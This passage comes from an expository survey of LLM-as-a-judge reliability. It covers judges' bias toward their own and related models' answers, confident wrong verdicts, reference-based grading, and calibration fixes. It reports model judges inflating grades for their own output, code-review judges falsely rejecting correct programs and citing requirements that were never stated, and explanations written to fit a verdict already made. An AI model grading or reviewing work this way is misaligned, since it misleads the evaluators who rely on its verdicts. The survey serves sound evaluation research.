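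Raw scores can make a judge seem harsh on its own answers even when it favours them. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, but ranked them more than two places higher. This can happen when a strict judge gives its own answers low scores and other models' answers even lower ones.

This method doesn't show which judges were right, and the researchers had not finished checking the results against doctors' opinions. It also can't distinguish a judge's preference for its own answers from a standard it applies consistently to all answers. A model that writes cautious answers may, as a judge, rank cautious answers highly whoever wrote them.

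### Criteria that a program can check

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, removed most of the doubt about quality by using tasks with known results. Their twelve judges graded one another's output on IFEval, which has instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems with automatic tests. The judge saw one output and one criterion and decided whether the output met it, after a program had already established the correct verdict.

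The researchers looked only at criteria that the output failed, and calculated how often the judge wrongly passed them. They then compared the judge's error rate on its own output with its average error rate on output from unrelated models:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{share of its own failures that the judge passes}}{\text{average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes}}$$

A judge that is equally lenient towards every model has a ratio of 1. On LiveCodeBench, eight of the twelve judges had ratios clearly above 1. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.0 for GPT-OSS-120B and 20.2 for GPT-5. On IFEval, eleven judges had ratios above 1, but most of the differences were too small to be certain.

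Despite its high ratio, GPT-5 was the most accurate of the twelve judges on LiveCodeBench, with 97% of its verdicts correct. A very accurate judge can have a very high ratio. For example, a judge that wrongly passes 1% of other models' failures and 20% of its own has a ratio of 20. The same arithmetic may explain why more reasoning raised both Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on IFEval, from 84% to 92%, and its ratio, from about 1.0 to 1.6.

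A strong model's failures also tend to be on hard problems, where any judge would make more mistakes. Pombal and colleagues therefore grouped the outputs by how accurately all twelve judges had graded them. GPT-5's ratio was still about 14 in the two hardest groups. GPT-OSS-120B's ratio was higher in the easier groups but fell to 1.1 in the hardest, with an interval that included 1. Difficulty therefore explains some, but not all, of the self-preference.

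Even with this control, a model could grade its own program too highly for a reason unrelated to preference. If it misinterprets the problem when writing the program, it may make the same mistake when grading it. Hiding the author or changing the style wouldn't prevent this.

The team also used HealthBench, whose criteria for medical conversations include subjective ones such as tone. No correct verdicts were available, so they used the majority vote of five large judges from different developers as the reference. After they allowed for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 points too many out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 too many. The two Llama judges graded their own failures more strictly than those of unrelated models.

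To control for difficulty, the researchers used only criteria that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed, according to a majority vote of the judges. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own answers 1.46 times as often as Claude's. The majority vote can hide bias because it includes a judge from the same family. When the researchers excluded the judge's family from the vote, GPT-OSS-120B's ratio rose from 1.00 to about 1.3.

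### Its own mistake or another model's

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested how much of the reported bias comes from judges guessing on hard questions. They took questions where the judge's own answer was worse than a reference model's answer, and measured the probability that the judge would vote for its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with one from another model that had also lost to the same reference, and repeated the measurement. Self-preference is the difference:

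$$\Delta = P(\text{judge votes for its own inferior answer}) - P(\text{judge votes for another model's inferior answer})$$

On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.5% and other models' wrong answers 35.2%, so it showed almost no bias towards its own. For Llama 3.3 70B the figures were 65.4% and 42.1%, a difference of about 23 percentage points that the difficulty of the questions doesn't explain.

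The researchers report that only 10.4% of the measured self-preference across 37,448 comparisons exceeded this baseline. That figure matches a simple average of the reduction in bias over 50 experiments, including those where the difference became negative, so it doesn't mean that every judge lost nine-tenths of its bias. Self-preference was still statistically significant in 28 of the 54 experiments in their main results.

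The other four experiments repeated 2024 work by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng that linked self-preference in news summaries to a model's ability to recognise its own text. With the baseline, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave other models' inferior summaries 18 to 23 points more probability than their own. This result depends on another judge, GPT-5, which determined which summaries were inferior.

A matched answer can still contain a different mistake from the judge's, and a less obvious mistake would attract more votes. Roytburg and colleagues therefore ran one check using only answers with the same mistake as the judge's, and another using only models of similar ability. Both checks gave similar results, with more uncertainty.

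The results of Roytburg and colleagues conflict less with those of Pombal and colleagues than they first appear to. Most of the models Roytburg and colleagues tested date from 2023 and 2024, and the bias that remained on MMLU was concentrated in the larger ones. Their matching rule also allowed answers from models related to the judge into the baseline, so subtracting it could remove preference for related models along with the effect of guessing. Pombal and colleagues excluded related models from their comparison group. A difference in probabilities also grows less than a ratio when a judge makes few mistakes.

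### Relatives on the same panel

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied family preference separately from self-preference. The judges came from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families and never graded their own answers. Each judge compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, which gave 9,312 verdicts across all judges.

The gap between a judge's support for its own family and its support for the others mostly reflected answer quality rather than family preference. The Qwen judge favoured Qwen by 16 percentage points and the Yi judge showed no preference for Yi, but Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four and Yi's were the weakest.

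The researchers show the problem by splitting *P*(*j*,*c*), the average support that judge *j* gives to family *c*, into four parts:

$$P(j,c) = \mu + a_j + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

Here *μ* is the overall average, *a_j* is the judge's general leniency, *b_c* is the quality of the family's answers and *γ_jc* is the extra support this judge gives this family. Comparing families within one judge's verdicts gives (4/3)(*b* + *γ*), which includes quality. Comparing the four judges' support for one family gives (4/3)*γ*, because quality cancels out.

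With this correction, the Qwen and Yi judges each favoured their own family by 7.6 points. Qwen answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three judges, while Yi answers received 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. Gemma's preference was 8.4 points and Llama's was 3.4, and the average across the four judges was 6.7. Adding human verdicts on a subset of the comparisons as a measure of quality didn't reduce the effect. However, only two annotators provided those verdicts, and they agreed on only two-thirds of the items they labelled.

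Swapping the order of the answers also changed 55.4% of these judges' verdicts. The researchers counted those pairs as ties, which hides any family preference in them, so the true preference could be larger than 6.7 points.

Ansari and colleagues found a similar effect in newer models. Judges ranked their own family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. One of those two answers was always the judge's own, so this doesn't show that a judge favours its relatives as much as itself.

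### Recognition and familiarity

Researchers have proposed three causes for these preferences. A judge might recognise its own writing, prefer familiar text, or respond to a label that names the author. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) attributes the first idea to Panickssery and colleagues and the second to a 2024 paper by Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri.

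The usual measure of familiarity is perplexity, which is low when a judge predicts a text well. It is *e* raised to the average negative log-likelihood per token. A perplexity of 2 means that, on average, the judge was as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, average log-probabilities correspond to a perplexity of about 2 for text from the judge's own family and 4 for text from other families.

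Familiarity seems to account for part of the effect. When Awuni and colleagues added it to a regression that already controlled for quality and length, the coefficient for family preference fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, but remained statistically significant. They warn against treating the 61% as the share caused by familiarity, because good answers might also be easier to predict. They also measured only the first 400 characters of each answer.

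Pombal and colleagues instead compared outputs that were all easy for the judge to predict. In the quarter with the lowest perplexity, the ratio for LiveCodeBench was still 1.48, so familiarity can't be the only cause there. For HealthBench it was 1.03, but this is little evidence either way, since the nine open models in this test averaged about 1.0 on HealthBench without any control.

The evidence for recognition is weaker. Pombal and colleagues asked the same nine models whether they had written each output. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for the judges' own outputs that they recognised and 0.72 for those they didn't. This fits the idea that recognition causes the bias, but the causation could also run the other way. A model may be more likely to claim a program it thinks is correct, and it would then wrongly pass more of the programs it claimed.

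Hiding which model wrote each answer did not reduce the judges' bias towards their own answers. Ansari and colleagues tested 200 questions and found an average bias of 1.24 positions with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown. This suggests that explicit knowledge of the author is not the main cause, because showing the names should then have increased the bias.

### Labels without any difference in the text

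Chae and colleagues did find a strong effect of labels. They avoided differences in writing style by having ten models from 2026 each choose 20 story elements from the same list of 200 prewritten sentences. Each model did this 30 times, and all ten then scored the 300 selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence.

Without labels, the judges' estimated preference for their own selections was close to zero, at 0.003 points (95% interval −0.05 to 0.06). This estimate controls for quality and for each judge's strictness, and leaves out two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. Before these adjustments, Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than other models' selections, while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. Most of this reflected quality, since nearly every judge liked Kimi's selections.

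They then paired selections that a judge had scored about equally, one its own and one from another model, and labelled them either "your own selection" or "another language model". Half of the labels were false. The average scores were:

| Who made the selection | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

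The label changed the score by about 0.43 points, while the real author made almost no difference. Six of the ten judges both raised scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's, compared with the scores without labels. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro mainly raised scores for work labelled as their own, and GPT-5.5 mainly lowered scores for work labelled as another model's.

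In a smaller test with research proposals, labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20 points out of 10 and its novelty score by 0.24, but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12.

Two differences in design may explain why labels mattered here but hardly at all in the medical study. Chae and colleagues told the judge directly that the work was its own, while Ansari and colleagues showed model names, and a judge may not connect the name "GPT-5.6 Sol" with itself. The medical judges also ranked eight named answers together, so each name could signal a model's reputation as well as who wrote the answer.

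The lack of self-preference in the unlabelled test doesn't contradict the medical results either. Every model chose sentences from the same list, so the selections differed only in which sentences they included, and no judge could favour its own phrasing. The result suggests that a judge doesn't automatically favour its own choices, but it can't show whether a judge favours its own prose. Chae and colleagues present the result as evidence against the familiarity explanation, but it is weak evidence for the same reason.

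Authorship labels matter most in systems that have a model revise its own work. A prompt that calls a draft "your previous answer" could raise its grade even if another model wrote it.

### When the judge and a contestant share a developer

A high grade from a related judge may be correct, and none of these studies provides a standard amount to subtract for self-preference. On HealthBench alone, it ranged from zero to several points, depending on the judge. Benchmark authors can estimate the effect by having unrelated judges grade the same answers.

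Suppose a related judge gives a contestant 84 points and its rivals an average of 70, while unrelated judges give them 78 and 69. The related judge is six points more generous to the contestant but only one point more generous to the rivals, so it appears to favour the contestant by five points. A bias of this size means a three-point lead over the next model doesn't establish which is better, but it wouldn't change the order if the lead were 20 points. Some of the five points may reflect a legitimate difference in standards, and only an outside measure of quality, such as human grades or automatic tests, can distinguish that from bias.

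Adding judges from other developers usually reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, partly because judges from different developers share some errors. With a majority vote of five judges, Pombal and colleagues reduced the ratio for GPT-5's programs on LiveCodeBench from 20.2 to 4.2. Awuni and colleagues found that 18.5% of outcomes differed between a balanced panel of four model families and panels in which a judge shared a family with one of the two contestants. Not all of this difference was family preference, because removing any one family from the balanced panel also changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes.

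A panel with several developers can still depend almost entirely on one judge. Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *CAREBench*, test whether models respond safely to prompts that involve risks to children. Three judges score each response from 1 (safe) to 5, and the benchmark combines their scores:

$$s = 0.70\,s_{\text{Claude Opus 4.6}} + 0.25\,s_{\text{GPT-5.4}} + 0.05\,s_{\text{Gemini 3.1 Pro}}$$

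A response fails if *s* is at least 1.7. With whole-number scores, a 2 from Claude Opus 4.6 is enough to fail a response even if both other judges give it a 1. If Claude Opus 4.6 gives a 1 and the others both give a 3, *s* is 1.6 and the response passes.

All three judges are also among the models being graded, as is Claude Fable 5, which had the lowest failure rate at 2.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.1 and Kimi K2 failed on more than 30% of prompts, and GPT-5.4 failed on 58.0%. Being on the panel did little to protect GPT-5.4 from failing grades, because its own grade couldn't override a 2 from Claude Opus 4.6.

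There are good reasons to think these gaps aren't simply family preference. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues chose the weights to match human verdicts as closely as possible, and the panel agreed with parents about as well as parents agreed with one another (kappa of 0.55 against 0.52). When the panel passed one response to a prompt and failed another, people preferred the one that passed 89.3% of the time. But an average over all contestants can hide leniency towards one of them. Calculating each contestant's true-fail rate, using responses that people have judged unsafe, would check for this more directly. If the panel fails 90% of unsafe responses from other developers' models but only 60% of those from Claude models, part of Claude's lead comes from the panel's leniency.

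## Wrong verdicts given with high confidence

A judge with no connection to the models it grades can still pass wrong answers. One common reason is that it is checking an answer it couldn't have produced itself.

A judge can sometimes grade an answer it couldn't have produced, because checking can be easier than solving. Anyone can confirm that *x* = 7 solves a complicated equation by substituting 7 for *x*. Other answers can't be checked this way. If a model claims that two countries signed a treaty in 1843, a judge that doesn't know the date has nothing to test the claim against. It will still return a verdict, which will look the same as one based on knowledge.

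These errors also tend to occur where they do the most damage, because the hard questions a judge can't check are often the ones the model under test gets wrong.

### What a reference answer repairs

A judge given a reference answer only has to decide whether the answer it is grading matches the reference. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, checked a judge of this kind on short factual questions. The judge's labels matched a human annotator's on 98.0% of sampled answers to questions with one correct answer, and on 99.3% for questions with several. The annotator followed the same guidelines as the judge, so this agreement shows that the judge applied its references as instructed but doesn't show that the references were right.

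References can be incomplete, out of date or wrong. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) studies EVOUNA, a collection of open-ended answers by five question-answering systems, each labelled by whether it agrees with a list of references. Two annotators looked up the facts behind 400 of the answers. Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the sampled answers labelled wrong are factually correct, while about 4% of those labelled right are wrong.

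A judge that relies on the same list makes the same omissions. The table shows each grader's average score for wrong answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how far its average for correct answers fell below 1. Every grader except the exact-match rule used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the judge.

| Grader | Score given to wrong answers | Score withheld from correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with a reference | 0.010 | 0.821 |
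| Yes-or-no judge with references | 0.027 | 0.198 |
| Five-point judge with references | 0.071 | 0.161 |
| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 |

The yes-or-no judge rarely passed a wrong answer, but it withheld about a fifth of the credit that correct answers deserved. Running it again or adding more judges wouldn't fix this, because every run and every judge would use the same incomplete list.

FactForm, the researchers' own method, accepts an answer that matches a reference, unless the answer also contains a serious error about what the question asked. If there is no match, the judge consults a short note based on Wikipedia. A model writes the search queries from the question alone, so a wrong answer can't bias the search towards evidence that supports it.

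FactForm's advantage comes entirely from answers that are wrong according to the references. The plain yes-or-no judge made fewer errors on answers labeled correct in EVOUNA. FactForm also costs about four times as much per answer, and when GPT-6.1 Terra replaced DeepSeek as the judge, FactForm's average error was no lower than that of the reference-based judges. An evaluator with complete and current references has little reason to use FactForm.

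Leaving references out isn't a solution either. Feng and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Chalamalasetti and Vajjala which found that judges without a reference tend to give wrong answers too much credit.

### Two legal examinations

Comparing an answer with a reference is easy when each is a name or a date, but much harder when each is several pages of legal argument.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three models take the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. Each model drafted a judgment for the written part. The official examining committee graded the drafts, and so did GPT-4o, whose prompt included the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis.

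| Model that wrote the judgment | Committee's total | GPT-4o's total | Committee's marks for legal provisions | GPT-4o's marks for legal provisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The totals are out of 100, with a pass mark of 50. The committee failed all three models, while GPT-4o passed them all comfortably. Their scores were much closer for style and language, which carry only 10 points. The committee remarked that GPT-4.1's draft looked legitimate until one read it carefully, and GPT-4o seems to have graded it on how legitimate it looked. GPT-4o gave all three drafts 28 of the 30 points for legal provisions, although some of them cited articles that don't exist.

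Three drafts and one judge from 2024 are too few to estimate how often this happens. But the example shows that putting the correct analysis in the prompt doesn't guarantee the judge will use it.

Newer judges did better in a Thai study, but the study revealed a different problem. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, gave 26 language-model judges and three trained examiners the same 15 answers to bar-examination questions, along with the official grading regulation and reference answers. The judges and examiners gave similar grades on ten of the answers.

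The other five answered a question about a company director's authority. Some reached the right conclusion without naming the decisive section of the law, and the regulation doesn't specify how to grade that omission. Two examiners gave three such answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2. Of the 26 judges, 22 averaged close to the majority's range and three averaged between the two ranges. GPT-5.4 Nano came closest to the strict examiner, averaging 2.33, but no judge consistently graded as strictly as that examiner.

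Neither reading is clearly wrong, so the error is that the grades appear more settled than they are. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Over all 15 answers, it was 0.77 among three leading judges and 0.36 among the examiners. Someone who saw only the judges' grades wouldn't know that qualified examiners disagreed. With only three examiners, though, the study can't show how common the strict reading is among Thai examiners.

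Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that the usual way of choosing a judge makes this worse. Evaluators who pick the judge that agrees most with a panel's average tend to reject any judge that shares the minority's reading.

### Reviewers that reject correct code

Judges can also be too strict. For *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) collected more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a faulty one. Five models from 2024 and 2025 read the task description and one program, without running any tests, and decided whether the program met the description.

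On HumanEval, one of the three sources of tasks, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct programs when the prompt asked only for a verdict, and 73.2% when the prompt also asked it to explain and repair any fault it found. The longer prompt stopped it from accepting faulty programs, but it had accepted only 4 of 164 with the shorter one, so its overall accuracy fell from about 86% to 63%. On MBPP, another source, its false rejection rate rose from 35.9% to 87.9%. The longer prompt affected Claude Sonnet 4.5 less, raising its false rejection rate on HumanEval from 26.2% to 36.0%.

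The longer prompt asked for the verdict first, so GPT-4o rejected programs before writing any explanation. Its written explanations therefore can't have caused the extra rejections. The request to explain and repair faults may have made it more likely to report a fault.

Jin and Chen also sorted the reasons that the judges gave for 4,190 false rejections. In almost half, the judges claimed an error in the program's logic, often without giving an input that would make it fail. In another 14%, they cited a requirement that the description didn't contain. Some of those may have been reasonable readings of a vague description, since the judges had no tests to show what the task's author meant.

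### Three ways to read a judge's confidence

An evaluator could handle many of these errors if the judge were less confident when it was wrong, for example by passing uncertain items to a person. There are three common ways to measure that confidence:

- **Stated number:** the prompt asks the judge for a verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100.
- **Share of votes:** the evaluator runs the same prompt several times and takes the majority verdict. If eight runs out of ten choose A, the confidence is 80%.
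- **Token probability:** software reads the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B" and takes the larger one, after scaling them to add up to 1.

Vote shares, token probabilities and stated confidence scores measure different things. A vote share measures how often a judge repeats the same verdict, so a judge that always accepts $295 as the answer to the bookstore question gets 100%, even if that answer is wrong. A token probability is uninformative when the judge has already settled on the verdict in its written reasoning. A stated confidence score is also generated text, and it need not match how often the judge is right.

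The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It groups verdicts by confidence, compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\right|$$

Here *n_m* is the number of verdicts in group *m*, and *N* is the total. Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts at three levels of confidence:

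| Confidence | Verdicts | Right | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0 | 0.0 |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 | 3.0 |
| 95% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 25 | 12.5 |
| Total | 100 | 68 | 68% | | 15.5 |

The judge's expected calibration error (ECE) is 15.5 points. Because the judge is never underconfident, this equals its average confidence (83.5%) minus its accuracy (68%).

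ECE depends on how the evaluator groups the verdicts, and a judge can get a perfect score without separating right verdicts from wrong ones. A judge that stated 68% confidence for every verdict here would have an ECE of zero. Many studies therefore also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a judge that always states 50% scores 0.25. The judge in the table also scores 0.25, because its 15 errors at 95% confidence add so much to the average.

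### Fourteen judges on JudgeBench

Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured all three kinds of confidence on JudgeBench, a benchmark for judges. It has 350 pairs of answers to difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. One answer in each pair is correct and the other is subtly wrong. The 14 judges were current in mid-2025, and these are the results for seven of them:

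| Judge | Accuracy | ECE, stated number | ECE, share of votes | ECE, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 77.4% | 11.8 | 13.0 | not reported |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.9% | 12.1 | 7.2 | 6.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 18.0 | 34.5 | not reported |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 26.4 | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 39.3 | 47.1 | 45.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.0% | 47.4 | 54.3 | 53.5 |
| Mistral Nemo | 20.3% | 74.2 | 68.9 | 64.6 |

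The accuracy column comes from the run in which the models stated their confidence. If GPT-4o was overconfident at every level, its average stated confidence was about 89%, though only half its verdicts were right. Keeping only high-confidence verdicts would not reliably remove the wrong ones. On 43% of the pairs, Llama 3.3 70B's confidence was within 10 points of an end of the scale, which in practice should mean above 90%. It was right on only 54% of those pairs.

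Having a judge vote repeatedly made the problem worse for most judges that don't reason at length before answering, probably because these judges tend to give the same verdict every time. Repeated voting helped DeepSeek-R1 and three other judges that can reason first, but it didn't help all judges of this kind.

Small differences between judges in these results aren't reliable. For example, one table in the paper gives GPT-4o the calibration score that another table gives DeepSeek-V3, and vice versa.

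### How accuracy can fall below 50%

Mistral Nemo got 71 of 350 verdicts right. Choosing between the two answers at random would get about half right, so its score is far too low to be due to chance. The score must depend partly on how the researchers counted a right verdict, and the paper doesn't state the rule.

One likely explanation is that a pair counts as right only if the judge picks the correct answer in both orders. A judge that guessed at random would then score 25%, and one that always picked the first answer would score zero. Alternatively, the researchers may have counted unreadable replies as wrong, or the correct answer may have appeared more often in the position that the judge tends not to pick.

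Counting a pair as correct only if the judge is right in both presentation orders lowers measured accuracy and can also make a calibrated judge look overconfident. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time in each order, and its errors in the two orders are independent. It will be right in both orders on 49% of pairs. If it states 70% confidence in each verdict, it is perfectly calibrated, but comparing that confidence with the 49% would make it look overconfident by 21 percentage points.

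This probably wouldn't explain all of GPT-4o's error. If it was right in both orders on 49.7% of pairs, it was right in at most one order on the rest, so its accuracy on single verdicts was at most about 75%. With an average confidence of 89%, it would still have been at least 14 points overconfident. The overconfidence appears to be real, but 39 points may be a large overestimate.

### Where 2026 models stand

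*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 frontier models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Two models had better Brier scores than the human tester, so current systems can be well calibrated. Larger models and more reasoning generally helped, but the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and newer models weren't always better than older ones. Several models did worse than a baseline that guesses at random and reports a suitably low confidence.

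*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) also found that models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. One benchmark is therefore not enough to judge calibration. A model that always reports 90% confidence looks well calibrated on questions where it is right 90% of the time and very overconfident where it is right 60% of the time.

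Both studies had models answer questions rather than grade answers. A model could be well calibrated about its own answers and still be too confident when it grades someone else's, so these results don't show that a 2026 model's confidence is reliable when it acts as a judge.

### Combining several judges' critiques

Tian and colleagues also tested a remedy they call LLM-as-a-Fuser. Several judges grade a pair, and another model, the fuser, reads their verdicts, confidence scores and explanations before giving a final verdict.

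| Method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B alone | 77.4% | 11.8 |
| Majority vote of the judges | 80.0% | 10.8 |
| Qwen3 235B as fuser | 86.3% | 6.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 as fuser | 68.6% | 21.4 |
| GPT-4o as fuser | 49.7% | 44.1 |

In the run where judges stated their confidence, a simple majority vote was more accurate than any single judge. Qwen3 improved on the vote by overruling the majority correctly on 34 pairs and wrongly on 12. GPT-4o overruled the majority correctly on 6 pairs and wrongly on 112. Although GPT-4o had the explanations from judges whose majority was right 80% of the time, it did no better than when it judged alone.

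The choice of fuser therefore matters more than the method. Tian and colleagues tried 12 fusers on the same 350 pairs, so the best result probably overstates that fuser's performance somewhat. Even an excellent fuser has little information for correcting a mistake that every judge makes.

### Reading confidence from internal activations

When a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, used a judge's activations to predict whether its verdict was right. Their linear probe multiplies each activation at the last token by a fitted weight and adds up the results. They chose the weights to minimise the Brier score on comparisons with known answers and left the judge unchanged.

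They then tested the probes on two benchmarks that hadn't been part of the training data: JudgeBench, with 620 pairs in this case, and RewardBench, which the judges found easier. The figures are ECE in points:

| Judge | Stated, JudgeBench | Votes, JudgeBench | Probe, JudgeBench | Stated, RewardBench | Votes, RewardBench | Probe, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 14.5 | 22.4 | 7.7 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 6.7 |
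| Qwen 32B | 10.7 | 19.8 | 5.9 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 10.6 |
| J1 Llama 8B | 26.3 | 25.9 | 13.5 | 0.7 | 7.5 | 19.0 |

On JudgeBench, the probes' confidence estimates had roughly half the error of the judges' stated confidence and took about a tenth of the computation of repeated votes. On RewardBench, the probes did worse than stated confidence for all three judges. Radharapu and colleagues explain that the judges were usually right on RewardBench, so their habitual high confidence happened to match their accuracy, while the probes' estimates remained cautious. They argue that cautious estimates are useful where a wrong verdict has serious consequences. That is fair, but such estimates would also send many correct verdicts to human reviewers.

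Probes read a model's activations, so evaluators can't use them with judges available only through a company's interface. The researchers also told the judges to express their uncertainty in words before the verdict, so the probes may have relied partly on that wording.

The 14.5-point calibration error for Llama 70B is far below the 47.4 points that Tian and colleagues found for Llama 3.3 70B on JudgeBench. The studies used different prompts and numbers of pairs, and perhaps different scoring rules. A calibration error applies to a whole set-up, so it shouldn't be quoted as a fixed property of a model.

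### Carrying a calibration to another task

Recalibration needs only the judge's confidence scores and some correct labels. The simplest method, temperature scaling, has one adjustable number, *T*, which is separate from the temperature setting used to generate text:

$$q = \sigma\left(\frac{\text{logit}(s)}{T}\right), \qquad \text{logit}(s) = \log\frac{s}{1-s}, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

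The judge's original confidence is *s* and the corrected one is *q*. With *T* = 3, a confidence of 90% becomes about 68%, and 50% stays at 50%. Platt scaling has two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*:

$$q = \sigma(a \cdot \text{logit}(s) + b)$$

The extra term *b* can move all the scores up or down.

In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested whether a correction fitted on one task works on another. Their eight tasks included mathematics, summarisation and coding. A small model answered 40 questions from each task, and the judges stated the probability that each answer was correct. The main experiment used eight small open judges and all 56 ordered pairs of tasks, which gave 448 transfers. Five more judges and a second answering model brought the total to 1,176 transfers.

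The table gives the results of the main experiment. The average Brier scores follow from the published average without correction and the published changes.

| Correction | Task that supplied the labels | Average Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.414 | |
| Platt scaling | One other task | 0.362 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling | One other task | 0.267 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling | All seven other tasks | 0.251 | 17% |
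| Temperature scaling | The same task, 16 labels | 0.243 | 9% |

Platt scaling transfers badly to new tasks, probably because the intercept *b* depends on the share of correct answers in the original task. If 80% of the answers were correct in the original task but only 30% are correct in the new one, the correction raises confidence when it should lower it. In about a fifth of the fits, the slope *a* was almost zero, so the correction replaced every score with nearly the same number.

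Recalibrating with sixteen labels from the new task worked better than any correction from elsewhere. But the resulting score of 0.243 is barely better than the 0.25 a judge would get by stating 50% every time. For these small judges, recalibration mostly removed false confidence and added little useful information.

Platt scaling had larger effects, both good and bad, on a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its Brier score started at 0.232. Scaling fitted on another task worsened the score to 0.284 on average, while scaling fitted on 16 labels from the same task improved it to 0.180 and did not worsen it in any test. These results cover one judge, and each test used 24 answers, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

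Afrin and Shihab found only a weak correlation between the harm from transferring Platt scaling from one task to another and the difference in the tasks' shares of correct answers. The correlation was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55, and it dropped to 0.09 with answers from the second model. They also show why the difference can't be enough to predict the harm. Suppose a judge gives half of the answers a 25% chance of being correct and the other half a 75% chance. These figures are accurate in one task but reversed in another, where 75% of the low-scored answers and 25% of the high-scored ones are correct. Half of all the answers are correct in both tasks, yet the calibration error is zero in the first and 50 points in the second.

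The researchers derived a formal test that can prove a transferred correction has failed. It never raised a false alarm, but even with 1,024 labels it detected only 13% of the failures. An evaluator with a few labels from the new task should use them to refit the correction.

Temperature scaling doesn't make the judge better at separating right answers from wrong ones, however many labels are used, because it keeps the scores in the same order. The same is true of Platt scaling when *a* is positive. Recalibration can also change how many answers meet an existing pass mark. Platt scaling fitted on the other seven tasks cut the share of answers scoring at least 50% from 74% to 37%.

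Correcting a model's confidence requires accurate labels. Feng and colleagues chose between corrections to two models' confidence in their own answers by checking whether those answers exactly matched reference answers. On 141 test answers, the chosen corrections seemed to improve the Brier score by 0.239 under exact matching, but they worsened it by 0.103 when measured against human labels. Exact matching had marked 42% of the correct answers wrong, which favoured corrections that lowered confidence in those answers. With an 80% confidence threshold for accepting answers, the corrected scores led to 57 fewer correct answers accepted per 100 and 8 more wrong ones rejected. On a new set of questions, the corrections worsened the Brier score by only 0.017, which could be due to chance.

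## Explanations that leave out what moved the verdict

A judge's written explanation, like its stated confidence, can be a poor guide to whether its verdict is right. A typical explanation names a strength of the winning answer, such as being clearer or covering a case the other omits. But the explanation is generated text like any other, and when the verdict comes first, the judge writes the explanation to fit it.

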